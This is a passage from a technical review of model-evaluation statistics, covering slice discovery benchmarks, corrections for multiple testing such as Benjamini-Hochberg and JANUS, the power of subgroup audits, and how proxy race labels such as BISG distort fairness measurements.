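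Slice discovery methods look for high failure rates, so they can favour the failed images in a group over the successful ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this explains their results. They didn't test the explanation directly, but several participants said they wanted to see more images than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve other photographs to check their hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues recommend building tools that retrieve more images, especially ones that contradict the user's hypothesis.

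### Measuring coherence without slice labels

Asking people to judge coherence is slow, and comparing a slice with planted groups requires labels. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a measure that needs neither. It starts by finding each item's k nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The compactness of a slice S is then

compactness(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ

where |S| is the number of items in the slice, both sums run over those items, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if item j is one of item i's k nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the average number of an item's nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If k is 10 and an average of seven of each item's neighbours are in the slice, compactness is 7. Larger slices tend to contain more neighbours, so the measure can fairly compare only slices of the same size.

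The paper tested this on the celebrity faces, using samples of 150 images. Compactness rose from 0.07 for all faces to 0.35 for blond people and 0.38 for blond women, as it should if narrower groups are more coherent. But variance, a common measure of spread, was higher for blond men than for blond people in general, which would make the narrower group less coherent.

Ranking four slice discovery methods by compactness also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by precision-at-10 on 886 public settings from Domino's benchmark. The only difference was that Domino and Spotlight swapped places on correlation slices. This is encouraging, but four methods is a small sample. One of them, MCSD, comes from the same paper and chooses slices by maximising a combination of loss and compactness, so its high compactness score is partly a result of its design. MCSD also had the highest precision-at-10,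 which is better evidence that it works. On the celebrity faces, it found a slice of blond people whose sampled images all showed men. The model's accuracy was 33.8% on this slice and 76.4% on blond people overall.

A compact slice can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The 20 photographs of missed zebras all look alike, so they would probably form a compact slice, but they would be just as misleading. Compactness also depends on the embedding, so items could be close together for a reason a person can't recognise.

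### Predicting errors in new text

*Discover, Explain, Improve*, by Hua, Jin and colleagues, presents a benchmark called DEIM for text classifiers. Its nine datasets cover tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and toxicity. Each slice discovery method learns slices from labelled examples, then flags new, unlabelled examples that fall into the slices with high failure rates. Its score is the share of flagged examples that the classifier got wrong.

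The benchmark compares Domino with Edisa, a similar method that replaces the separate label for each item with a measure of how far the model's prediction was from the correct answer. It also includes a baseline that flags the examples about which the classifier was least confident. The table gives average scores for two of the three classifiers:

| Method | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63% | 51% |
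| Domino | 51% | 38% |
| Least confident examples | 51% | 47% |
| Random examples | 31% | 18% |

Domino was no better than the confidence baseline for BERT and worse for ELECTRA, although it flagged a different number of examples. Hua and colleagues tuned both slice discovery methods on only one dataset and one classifier, so Domino might do better with other settings. The test also doesn't require coherence, so a list of uncertain predictions can score well even if the examples share nothing that would help a developer understand the failures.

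DEIM separately tests whether methods can group errors that share a known feature, such as a reflexive pronoun or a long sentence. Edisa put 59% of the target errors into slices with high failure rates, and Domino put 54%. Precision was only about 19% for both. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes test sets in which half of the examples are target errors. Choosing examples at random should therefore give about 50%.

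### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The ranking of methods changes with the test. PlaneSpot came first on SpotCheck but last when the compactness paper ran four methods on Domino's benchmark. These are the precision-at-10 scores:

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
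| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

One likely reason is that PlaneSpot uses the evaluated model's own features, which Eyuboglu and colleagues had found to work poorly on rare and noisy-label slices. Domino and MCSD use CLIP instead. Domino's benchmark also gives PlaneSpot less chance to benefit from its strength on models with several failures.

Methods also tend to get the best overall results in the papers that introduce them, as Domino, PlaneSpot, MCSD, Edisa and CB-SLICE all did. The comparisons may still be fair, since researchers design methods to fix the problems that their tests measure. This pattern makes the user study more persuasive, because the four people who ran it had also developed PlaneSpot, and Domino did better than PlaneSpot.

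The GESD benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues at Apple built to test GH-ESD, uses natural failures instead of planted ones. Three experts studied the errors of four object detectors and defined 21 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching images to these kinds and to a similar set for image segmentation. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on the detection failures, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for FACTS, which the researchers had to adapt because it works on whole images. GH-ESD's candidate slices also covered 90% of the expert-defined failures, compared with 71% for HiBug2, according to a language model that judged whether the descriptions were related. However, the benchmark can't measure how well a method finds failures that the experts overlooked.

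Even the same method on the same dataset can get very different scores. Zhang and colleagues report a precision-at-10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 for an ordinary classifier. The difference may come from how they chose the evaluation images. In the official validation set, the type of bird doesn't correlate with the background, so the failing groups, such as land birds on water, are fairly common. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training data, where these groups are rare. Zhang and colleagues also tested Domino on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different surroundings, where it scored only about 0.25.

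## Testing whether a discovered slice is more than chance

Even if a model fails equally often on every kind of item, some slices will contain more failures than others by chance, and a slice discovery method will pick them out. This problem is separate from people misreading a slice, which the previous section described.

### How searching exaggerates the worst slice

Suppose a model fails on 20% of items of every kind, and an evaluator measures 100 slices of 20 items each, with no items in common. The average slice has four failures. Each slice has only a 1% chance of nine or more failures, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 slices has that many. The worst slice has a failure rate of about 44% on average, and its most common result is nine failures out of 20. If the evaluator then tests the model on 20 new items from that slice, the expected number of failures is four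 again, because the model's underlying failure rate there is still 20%.

Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. Some methods correct for it by calculation, but removing the bias tends to make an estimate more variable, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the problem in randomised experiments.

Summaries of the differences between groups have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined several such summaries, including the gap between the best and worst groups, and found that all of them overstate the true differences. For the variance between groups, they give the size of the error:

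expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8 / 20, or 0.008, so the slices' measured failure rates would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Sampling variance is larger for smaller groups, so an attribute with many small groups, such as language, can appear to matter more than one with a few large groups, such as age, when neither matters. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the observed variance corrects for this, but the result only helps show whether the groups differ, not which one has the problem.

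Evaluators often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws items from the dataset with replacement and recalculates the result. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical performance and found that 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after the correction, because resampling adds its own noise to the noise already in the data. When they subtracted both, the intervals contained the true variance in 93% to 99.7% of simulations, depending on the scenario. On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that an income model was better at identifying high earners in some racial and age groups than in others, but the corrected intervals included zero.

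*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a similar failure for the gap between the best and worst of ten language varieties. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true gap only 64% to 76% of the time when it was 10 points, and never when it was zero.

### Checking the slice on held-out items

The simplest remedy is to split the evaluation data before searching. The evaluator chooses candidate slices using a discovery set and measures their failure rates on a separate holdout set, so luck in the discovery set can't inflate the holdout result. This avoids what *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) calls "double dipping", which is choosing subgroups and estimating their effects on the same data.

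Splitting the data leaves fewer items for both discovery and checking. In the example, each set would have ten items from each slice. The worst slice in the discovery set would then have an average failure rate of about 55%, and the evaluator would have only ten items to check it with.

If the evaluator changes the slice's definition after seeing the holdout results, the holdout set becomes part of the search and is no longer an independent check.

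### Permutation tests and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A permutation test measures how large a difference in failure rates chance alone would produce. It keeps the slices as they are, shuffles which items count as failures, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the observed one.

In the example, nine failures out of 20 would give a p-value of about 1% if the evaluator had chosen the slice in advance. To account for searching 100 slices, the evaluator can instead record the number of failures in the worst slice after each shuffle. About 63% of shuffles would produce a slice with nine or more failures, so finding one in the real data is not evidence of a problem.

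This test assumes that failures were equally likely to fall on any of the items. If ten questions concern the same document, the model may fail on all of them together, and the test will then overstate the evidence.

An evaluator with several candidate slices can test each one separately and adjust for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number. With 100 slices, a 5% threshold becomes 0.05%, and a slice in the example would need at least 12 failures out of 20 to meet it. The correction limits the chance of even one false report, but it misses many real problems. A slice with a true failure rate of 50% would have at least 12 failures only a quarter of the time.

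The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported slices that are false, averaged over many repeated audits. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroups as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m groups and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a limit of kq/m, where q is the false discovery rate that the evaluator will accept.
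3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and report the first k groups.

Suppose there are ten slices and q is 10%, so the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.024 and 0.028, and the rest are above 0.10. The third p-value is within its limit, so the procedure reports all three slices, even though the second is above its own limit of 0.02. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would report only the first.

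Neither adjustment can correct for a slice definition that depends on the model's output. Bissoto and colleagues, for example, applied a Bonferroni correction to clusters of heart X-rays that were defined this way.

### Collecting or generating fresh items

A holdout set may contain few members of a rare slice because it is limited to the data originally sampled. If the slice is clearly defined, the evaluator can collect more. With 100 new items instead of 20, the standard error in the example would fall from about 9 percentage points to 4.

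The evaluator must choose these items because they match the definition, without knowing whether the model fails on them. This rules out using questions from a search like ProbeLLM's.

When no more real items are available, a generative model may be able to produce synthetic ones. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes 3S Testing, a method for tabular data. It trains a generator on the whole test set, uses the generator to create more members of a small group, and measures the evaluated model's performance on them.

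They checked the estimates against a much larger set of real data. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, estimates from synthetic items had an average error of 11.9, compared with 20.3 for estimates from the few real items in the ordinary test set. They also trained several generators and used their disagreement to calculate an interval for each estimate. These intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true performance more often.

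Although the generator has seen only the original test set, it can improve the estimate for a small group by applying relationships learned from all the data. This reduces noise if the group follows the same relationships as the rest of the data. But a hidden failure may exist because the group is different, and if the few real members don't show that difference, the synthetic ones probably won't either. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real samples. Synthetic items are therefore more useful for reducing noise in an estimate than for confirming that an unexpected slice is real.

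### JANUS: comparing real attributes with shuffled ones

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine a search for patterns with a holdout check in a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a question is long, and compares the failure rates of items with and without each one:

1. **Measure the real gaps.** For each attribute, calculate the difference in failure rate on the discovery set.
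2. **Make decoys.** Pick an attribute at random and shuffle its yes-or-no values across the items. The decoy has the same number of "yes" items as the original but no real connection with the errors. Repeat this 100 or 200 times.
3. **Choose a threshold.** For each possible threshold, estimate what share of the attributes above it would be there by chance. Use the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%.
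4. **Check the holdout set.** Confirm an attribute only if its gap is in the same direction, is at least 10 percentage points, and has enough items on both sides.

The estimate in the third step is called the estimated false discovery proportion:

estimated false discovery proportion = (L/K) × D / R

L is the number of real attributes and K is the number of decoys. R and D are the numbers of real attributes and decoys, respectively, whose gaps reach the threshold. Suppose six of ten real attributes and eight of 200 decoys reach it. Since 4% of the decoys reach it, we would expect about 0.4 of the ten real attributes to do so by chance. Dividing 0.4 by 6 gives 6.7%, which is under the limit.

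Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a built-in difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed a chain of three. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten attributes:

| Attribute | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it | Gap in discovery set | Gap in holdout set |
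|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, confusing names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five attributes all involve long chains, so they probably reflect one weakness. In several errors, the model returned a code from partway along the chain. The three largest gaps shrank in the holdout set and the three smallest grew, as one would expect if luck had contributed to the ranking.

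They then applied JANUS to two public benchmarks with the same model. MuSiQue contains questions that require facts from several paragraphs. LongBench v2 tests understanding of long texts, though this audit used only 115 of its shorter examples. JANUS confirmed none of the seven attributes on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench v2. SliceLine, an algorithm that searches combinations of attributes, found groups with high failure rates on both. On LongBench v2, the rates in these groups were 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall.

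In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 attributes had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one of these passed an ordinary permutation test, with a p-value of 0.8%. Questions with this attribute, a high density of names and similar phrases, had a failure rate 36 points lower than other questions. In the holdout set, the difference shrank to 5 points. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests would have screened out this attribute even without a holdout set, because its adjusted p-value was 28%.

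JANUS offered no advantage over standard tests in these audits. Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six attributes in the controlled task and none on the benchmarks. JANUS also produced more false reports. To measure these, the researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern either method found was false:

| Chance of at least one false confirmation | Benjamini-Hochberg | JANUS |
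|---|---|---|
| Controlled task | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

The holdout check had already removed most of the false patterns. Before that check, JANUS selected at least one attribute in 23% of the LongBench v2 simulations, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg.

JANUS probably did worst on LongBench v2 because it used only 100 decoys for 41 attributes. If no attribute has a real effect, the largest of the 141 gaps will belong to an attribute rather than a decoy about 29% of the time, ignoring ties and overlap between attributes. When that happens, no decoy has a gap that large, so the estimated false discovery proportion is zero. Increasing the decoys to 1,000 reduced the chance of a false confirmation from 8.4% to 3.7%.

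### Why finding nothing is weak evidence of even performance

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Repantis and colleagues estimated the power of JANUS by simulating audits in which one attribute, present in half the items, raised the failure rate above a baseline of 40%:

| Audit size | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 15-point gap | Gap confirmed 80% of the time |
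|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled task | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS would therefore have missed a 15-point gap on MuSiQue about nine times out of ten, so its failure to confirm anything there is weak evidence that the model performs evenly.

Rare slices are even harder to confirm. Suppose the failure rate is 40% inside a slice and 20% outside it. By the researchers' approximation, passing the holdout check 80% of the time would take about 57 holdout items if the slice made up half of them, but about 440 if it made up 4%. These figures don't include the chance of missing the slice in the discovery set. JANUS also requires a minimum gap in the holdout set, so more data wouldn't help it reliably confirm a true gap of less than 10 points.

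Other audits have the same difficulty. *KAISEN* (2026), which examines models that predict patients' risks, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap in error rates 80% of the time takes roughly 8,000 patients per group. In its simulations, the power, or chance of detecting such a gap, was 73% with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000. With 500 per group, the power was 9%. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

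*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a content moderation system and found that it wrongly flagged safe posts 8 percentage points more often when their language was unknown than when they were in English. But the system made only two errors on 12 safe posts of unknown language and four on 46 in English, so one fewer error in the unknown group would have eliminated the gap. The audit had about an 11% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. For an 80% chance, the true gap would have had to be roughly 36 to 41 points.

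The choice of test also affects the power to detect differences. In simulations by *FairTree* (2026), a permutation test had almost no power to detect moderate differences that a fluctuation test could detect. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports that its own test had more power than a t-test when it combined each with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, particularly on skewed data.

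Audits that combine several attributes soon produce groups too small to test reliably. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators must then decide who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that it falls below a required standard for some group, while a "pessimist" rejects it unless the data show that it meets the standard for every group.

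Suppose the required accuracy is 70% and a group has 20 test items. Any measured accuracy from 55% to 80% would pass the optimist's rule but fail the pessimist's. The optimist's rule makes it easy to approve a model by collecting little data on small groups, so the pessimist's rule seems safer where errors could do serious harm.

Himmelreich and colleagues also criticise the fairness measure of Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap by its prevalence. This weighting keeps noisy estimates for small groups from dominating the result. But if the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member.

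### Confidence bounds for many groups at once

An evaluator can also calculate how large a difference might be, rather than only test whether it exists. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is reliable for one group chosen in advance, but not for the group that looks worst among many. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) calculate bounds for every group in a collection, with a 95% chance that all of them are correct. The evaluator can therefore pick any of these groups after seeing the results and still rely on its bound. The collection can be infinite if it has bounded VC dimension, a condition that Kearns and colleagues also required.

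Their method uses a bootstrap, but applies it to all the groups together:

1. Draw a new sample from the test data, with replacement and of the same size.
2. For each group, calculate how far its result in the new sample differs from its original result, and adjust this difference for the group's size.
3. Record the largest adjusted difference across all the groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded differences don't exceed.
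5. Use this value to set the margin of error for every group, converting it back to each group's size.

A margin that holds for all slices at once must be wider than one for a single slice. In the example with 100 slices, an ordinary one-sided margin for a slice of 20 items is about 15 percentage points. If the worst slice has an observed failure rate of 45%, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that its true rate, which is 20%, is at least 30%. A margin that holds for all 100 slices is about 29 points, which lowers the bound to 16%, below the true rate. Both margins use a normal approximation, which is rough for slices this small. Overlapping groups can need a smaller margin than the same number of separate groups, because their sampling errors rise and fall together.

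In the simplest version of the method, the bounds for small groups are too wide to be useful. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the differences by group size so that, for groups above a chosen prevalence such as 1%, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, as in an ordinary confidence bound. This makes the bounds for the largest groups somewhat wider. Below the chosen prevalence, halving a group's size makes its margin four times as wide under the recommended settings. The method can't give a useful bound for a group with no members in the sample.

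One experiment used prediction intervals designed to contain the correct value 90% of the time. In two groups, the intervals' true rates of containing it were 92.4% and 89.5%, but with 400 test points the method could guarantee rates of only 81.1% and 80.1%. The guarantee is also exact only for large samples. In simulations with 100 test points, bounds that should have held simultaneously in 90% of trials did so in about 82% to 84%.

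Cherian and Candès also audited COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They considered 58 groups defined by race, sex and age (one passage says 48). For each group, they calculated an interval for how much the share of people labelled "high-risk" who reoffended differed from the share among white defendants, with 90% confidence across all the intervals together. They conclude that the results support the developer's claim of equal predictive value for several groups of African-American defendants, but not all. A wide interval that includes zero is only weak evidence of equality.

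They also looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were labeled "high-risk" at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 10%, because they consider a false alarm less serious than wrongly certifying that a model works well for a group. The procedure flagged younger African-American defendants and nearly every group under 25, so an audit by race alone would have missed part of the pattern.

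## Inferring a missing attribute and how its errors distort the result

The tests in the previous section require knowing which items belong to each group. If the data don't record an attribute, evaluators often guess it from a proxy and put some items in the wrong group. These errors can shrink a gap in failure rates, exaggerate it, or create one where none exists.

### Guessing race from a surname and an address

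US lenders must not discriminate by race, but the law generally bars them from asking people who apply for credit cards or car loans what race they are. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, describe how regulators have instead used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate applicants' race. BISG combines two figures from the census. P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to racial group r, and P(g | r) is the share of people in that group who live in area g. The probability that a person with this surname and address belongs to the group is

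P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all racial groups. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. If four in every 10,000 Black Americans live in a certain area, but only one in every 10,000 white Americans, a resident with this surname has a 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6), or 73%, chance of being Black.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that relatives with the same surname may live near each other, which breaks this assumption.

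According to Chen and colleagues, BISG supported a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that BISG exaggerated racial disparities. Insurance regulators are now considering similar methods, including in Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers.

Technology companies use proxies too. Meta has predicted users' race from their zip codes to check its systems for bias, according to *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022). Classifiers and language models can also label test items. For example, Yang and colleagues used a language model to label which comments related to Muslims. The same algebra applies to all of these proxies.

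### When labelling errors are unrelated to failure

Suppose a test has 10,000 items, of which 5% belong to a group. The model fails on 30% of the group's members and 5% of non-members. The proxy's sensitivity, the share of members it finds, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-members it leaves out, is 95%. Assume for now that, among members and among non-members, the proxy's errors are independent of whether the model fails.

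| Proxy's label | Real members | Real non-members | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 400 | 475 | 144 | 16.4% |
| Non-member | 100 | 9,025 | 481 | 5.3% |

The true gap is 25 percentage points, but the observed gap is only 11. Non-members are so numerous that the 5% the proxy mislabels as members outnumber the members it correctly identifies.

The size of the shrinkage depends on two shares. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of items labelled "member" that really are members, here 400 of 875, or 45.7%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of items labelled "non-member" that really are non-members, here 98.9%. If the true failure rates are f₁ for members and f₀ for non-members, the observed rates are

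r₁ = PPV · f₁ + (1 − PPV) · f₀

r₀ = (1 − NPV) · f₁ + NPV · f₀

Subtracting one from the other gives

r₁ − r₀ = (PPV + NPV − 1) · (f₁ − f₀)

In the example, the factor is 0.446, so the observed gap is 0.446 × 25, or about 11.2 points. The evaluator undoes the shrinkage by dividing the observed gap by the factor, which gives 25 points again. The non-members' failure rate is then r₀ − (1 − NPV) × 25, or 5%, and the members' rate is 25 points higher, or 30%.

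A proxy's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much the observed gap shrinks. The proxy in the example labels 94% of items correctly, but the observed gap is less than half of the true one. If half of the items belonged to the group, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of only 87.5%, but the observed gap would be 77% of the true one. The gap therefore tends to shrink most when the group is rare. An evaluator who measures PPV on data where the group is more common than in the evaluation data will correct by too little.

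### When the proxy misses the members who fail most

The proxy and the evaluated model may make errors on the same inputs, such as blurred images. Suppose the model fails on 20% of the 400 group members the proxy finds and 70% of the 100 it misses. The group's true failure rate is still 30%, and the proxy's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. But the observed gap falls to 6.1 points, and dividing by 0.446 gives 13.8 points instead of 25.

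The correction can also make a good estimate worse. Suppose the proxy's errors are again unrelated to failure among members, but the 475 non-members it mislabels have a failure rate of 25%, while the rate for all non-members is still 5%. The observed gap is then 23.1 points, which is nearly right, but the correction raises the estimate to 51.7 points.

To calculate the rate correctly, the evaluator needs separate proxy error rates for the model's failures and successes. In the example with the missed members, the proxy finds 91% of the members on whom the model succeeds but only 53% of those on whom it fails. With these two figures, the evaluator could recover the true rate of 30%. But measuring them directly requires knowing the true group of some items on which the model failed, and the evaluator lacks those labels.

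### Hard labels and probability weights

BISG produces probabilities, so an evaluator must decide how to use them. The common approach is to set a threshold, such as 80%, assign each person to a group if its probability exceeds the threshold, and leave out everyone else. Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead. A person with a 73% chance of being Black then counts as 0.73 of a person in the average for Black applicants. For failure rates, the estimate is

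weighted failure rate = Σ qᵢFᵢ / Σ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability that item i belongs to the group and Fᵢ is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise.

To find the bias of this estimate, let M be 1 for members and 0 for non-members, let Z be the information the proxy uses, and let p be the group's prevalence. If the probabilities are correct, q is the average of M among items with the same Z. With enough data, the weighted rate approaches E[E(M | Z) · E(F | Z)] / p, where E means an average. The true rate is E[E(M·F | Z)] / p. For each value of Z, the average of a product minus the product of the averages is the covariance, so

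weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(M, F | Z)] / p

The weighted estimate is therefore right if members and non-members with the same proxy information fail equally often. If members fail more often, the estimate understates the group's failure rate. This matters for hidden failures, because a model that has trouble with an accent will probably fail more often on people with that accent than on neighbours who have similar surnames but not the accent.

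Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with hard labels using two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A threshold of 50% labels everyone in the rich area A and everyone in the poor area B. The table shows the gap in loan approvals under two of their lending policies and a third that reverses who is favoured:

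| Lending policy | Approved in rich area | Approved in poor area | True gap | Hard labels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | Everyone | Nobody | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B | A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A | A 80%, B 70% | A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Under the income-only policy, the formula for unrelated errors predicts an observed gap of 16 points. The observed gap is actually 100 points, because the proxy mislabels exactly the members of B who got loans and the members of A who didn't. Weights give the right answer here because neighbours always get the same decision. They overstate the gap when members of B do better than their neighbours from A, and understate it when they do worse.

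The error from hard labels is harder to predict because two effects can work in opposite directions. If members of B who live mostly among their own group do worse than those who live elsewhere, hard labels tend to exaggerate the gap between A and B. If A does better than B within the same areas, the exaggeration is smaller. A higher threshold excludes more people from mixed areas, which usually increases the effect of differences between areas.

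Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They used only the racial make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood as the proxy. Hard labels overstated the gaps in approvals between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and a threshold of 90% excluded 63% of applicants. Weights understated these gaps, because in most neighbourhoods lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The two estimates therefore fell on either side of the true gaps, but evaluators can't count on this, because both estimates are too high under the policy that favours B.

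Weighting also requires accurate probabilities. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) warns that an off-the-shelf race proxy may not be calibrated for the people in a particular audit. Of the people it gives a 70% chance of belonging to a group, the share who actually belong could be quite different from 70%.

### Proxy race in an insurance audit

Many audits use regression, which can compare groups while holding other factors constant. To see how using proxy race affects the results, Xin and colleagues used records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They then predicted each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and kept only the most probable race.

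The researchers describe these labels as relatively accurate, at 86.1% for white voters and 73.9% for Black voters, but these figures are positive predictive values. Their counts show that the method correctly identified only 65% of Black voters and labelled another 32% as white.

These errors mix the groups. The average premium for people labelled Black includes many white voters, and the average for people labelled white includes many Black voters. Xin and colleagues calculated the effect of this mixing alone, then ran the regression with the proxy labels:

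| Method | Extra monthly premium for Black voters, compared with white voters |
|---|---|
| Reported race | $2.66 |
| Mixing alone | $1.71 |
| Proxy race | $3.42 |

Mixing alone would have reduced the measured gap by about a third, but the proxy overstated the gap by 29%, probably because both predicted race and the premium depend on address. White voters in mostly Black areas are more likely to be labeled "Black", and they also pay those areas' premiums. With controls for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with proxy race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

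For Hispanic voters, the proxy slightly understated the gap before these controls, at $3.32 instead of $3.55. A proxy can therefore err in different directions for different groups in one dataset.

Premiums in this dataset depend only on ZIP code, age and gender, so neighbours of different races pay similar amounts. Chen and colleagues' formula therefore suggests that probability weights would have done better than hard labels. Xin and colleagues didn't test this because they compared only hard labels.

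### Estimating error rates from several proxies

Zhu and colleagues derive a general limit on how far a gap measured with hard proxy labels can be from the true one:

error ≤ (2/K) Σₖ (h̄ₖVₖ + δₖEₖ)

K is the number of possible model outputs, such as "high-risk" and "low-risk". For each output k, h̄ₖ is the rate at which the model gives that output, averaged over the true groups, and δₖ is the largest difference between any group's rate and that average. Eₖ measures the proxy's errors, and Vₖ measures how much those errors depend on the model's output within each true group.

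With two groups, two outputs and errors unrelated to the output, the limit becomes

error ≤ true gap × [(1 − PPV) + (1 − NPV)]

For the failure rates in the first worked example, this gives about 14 points, which matches the difference between the true gap of 25 and the observed gap of 11. The V term is more worrying because it doesn't depend on the true gap. If a proxy's errors depend on the model's output, a model that treats two groups identically can appear to treat them differently.

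Zhu and colleagues recommend trusting proxy results only when the proxy is accurate and the true gap is small. Evaluators often use proxies because they suspect a large gap, so this advice rules out many of the cases that matter most.

Their alternative is to estimate the proxy's error rates by comparing three proxies, assuming that all three have the same sensitivity and specificity and make their errors independently. The three unknowns are then sensitivity, specificity and the group's prevalence. Two proxies aren't enough, because the shares of items with zero, one or two "member" labels add up to 1, which leaves only two independent figures. A third proxy raises the number of independent figures to three. The evaluator can then use the error rates in a calculation similar to the inversion above. This calculation can use separate rates for each model output, so it doesn't need to assume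 that the errors are unrelated to the output.

The method requires the proxies to make independent errors, which is hard to arrange. Three classifiers that predict race from names will probably misclassify many of the same names. Their agreement would then make them look more accurate than they are.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on models trained to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, using three name classifiers with an average accuracy of 69%. The table shows the error in the measured gap between Black and non-Black defendants, as a share of the true gap:

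| Method | Error across seven models |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 41–51% |
| Probability weights | 58–67% |
| Correction with one set of error rates | 11–31% |
| Correction with separate error rates for each output | 15–45% |

Using one set of error rates worked better than using separate rates, which are more accurate in theory. The researchers suggest that the requirements for separate rates may not have held within the smaller sets of people who received each prediction. Correction can also make the estimate worse when the proxy is fairly good. In a test on celebrity faces with an 82% accurate proxy, correcting with one set of error rates increased the error from 7% to 21% of the true gap.

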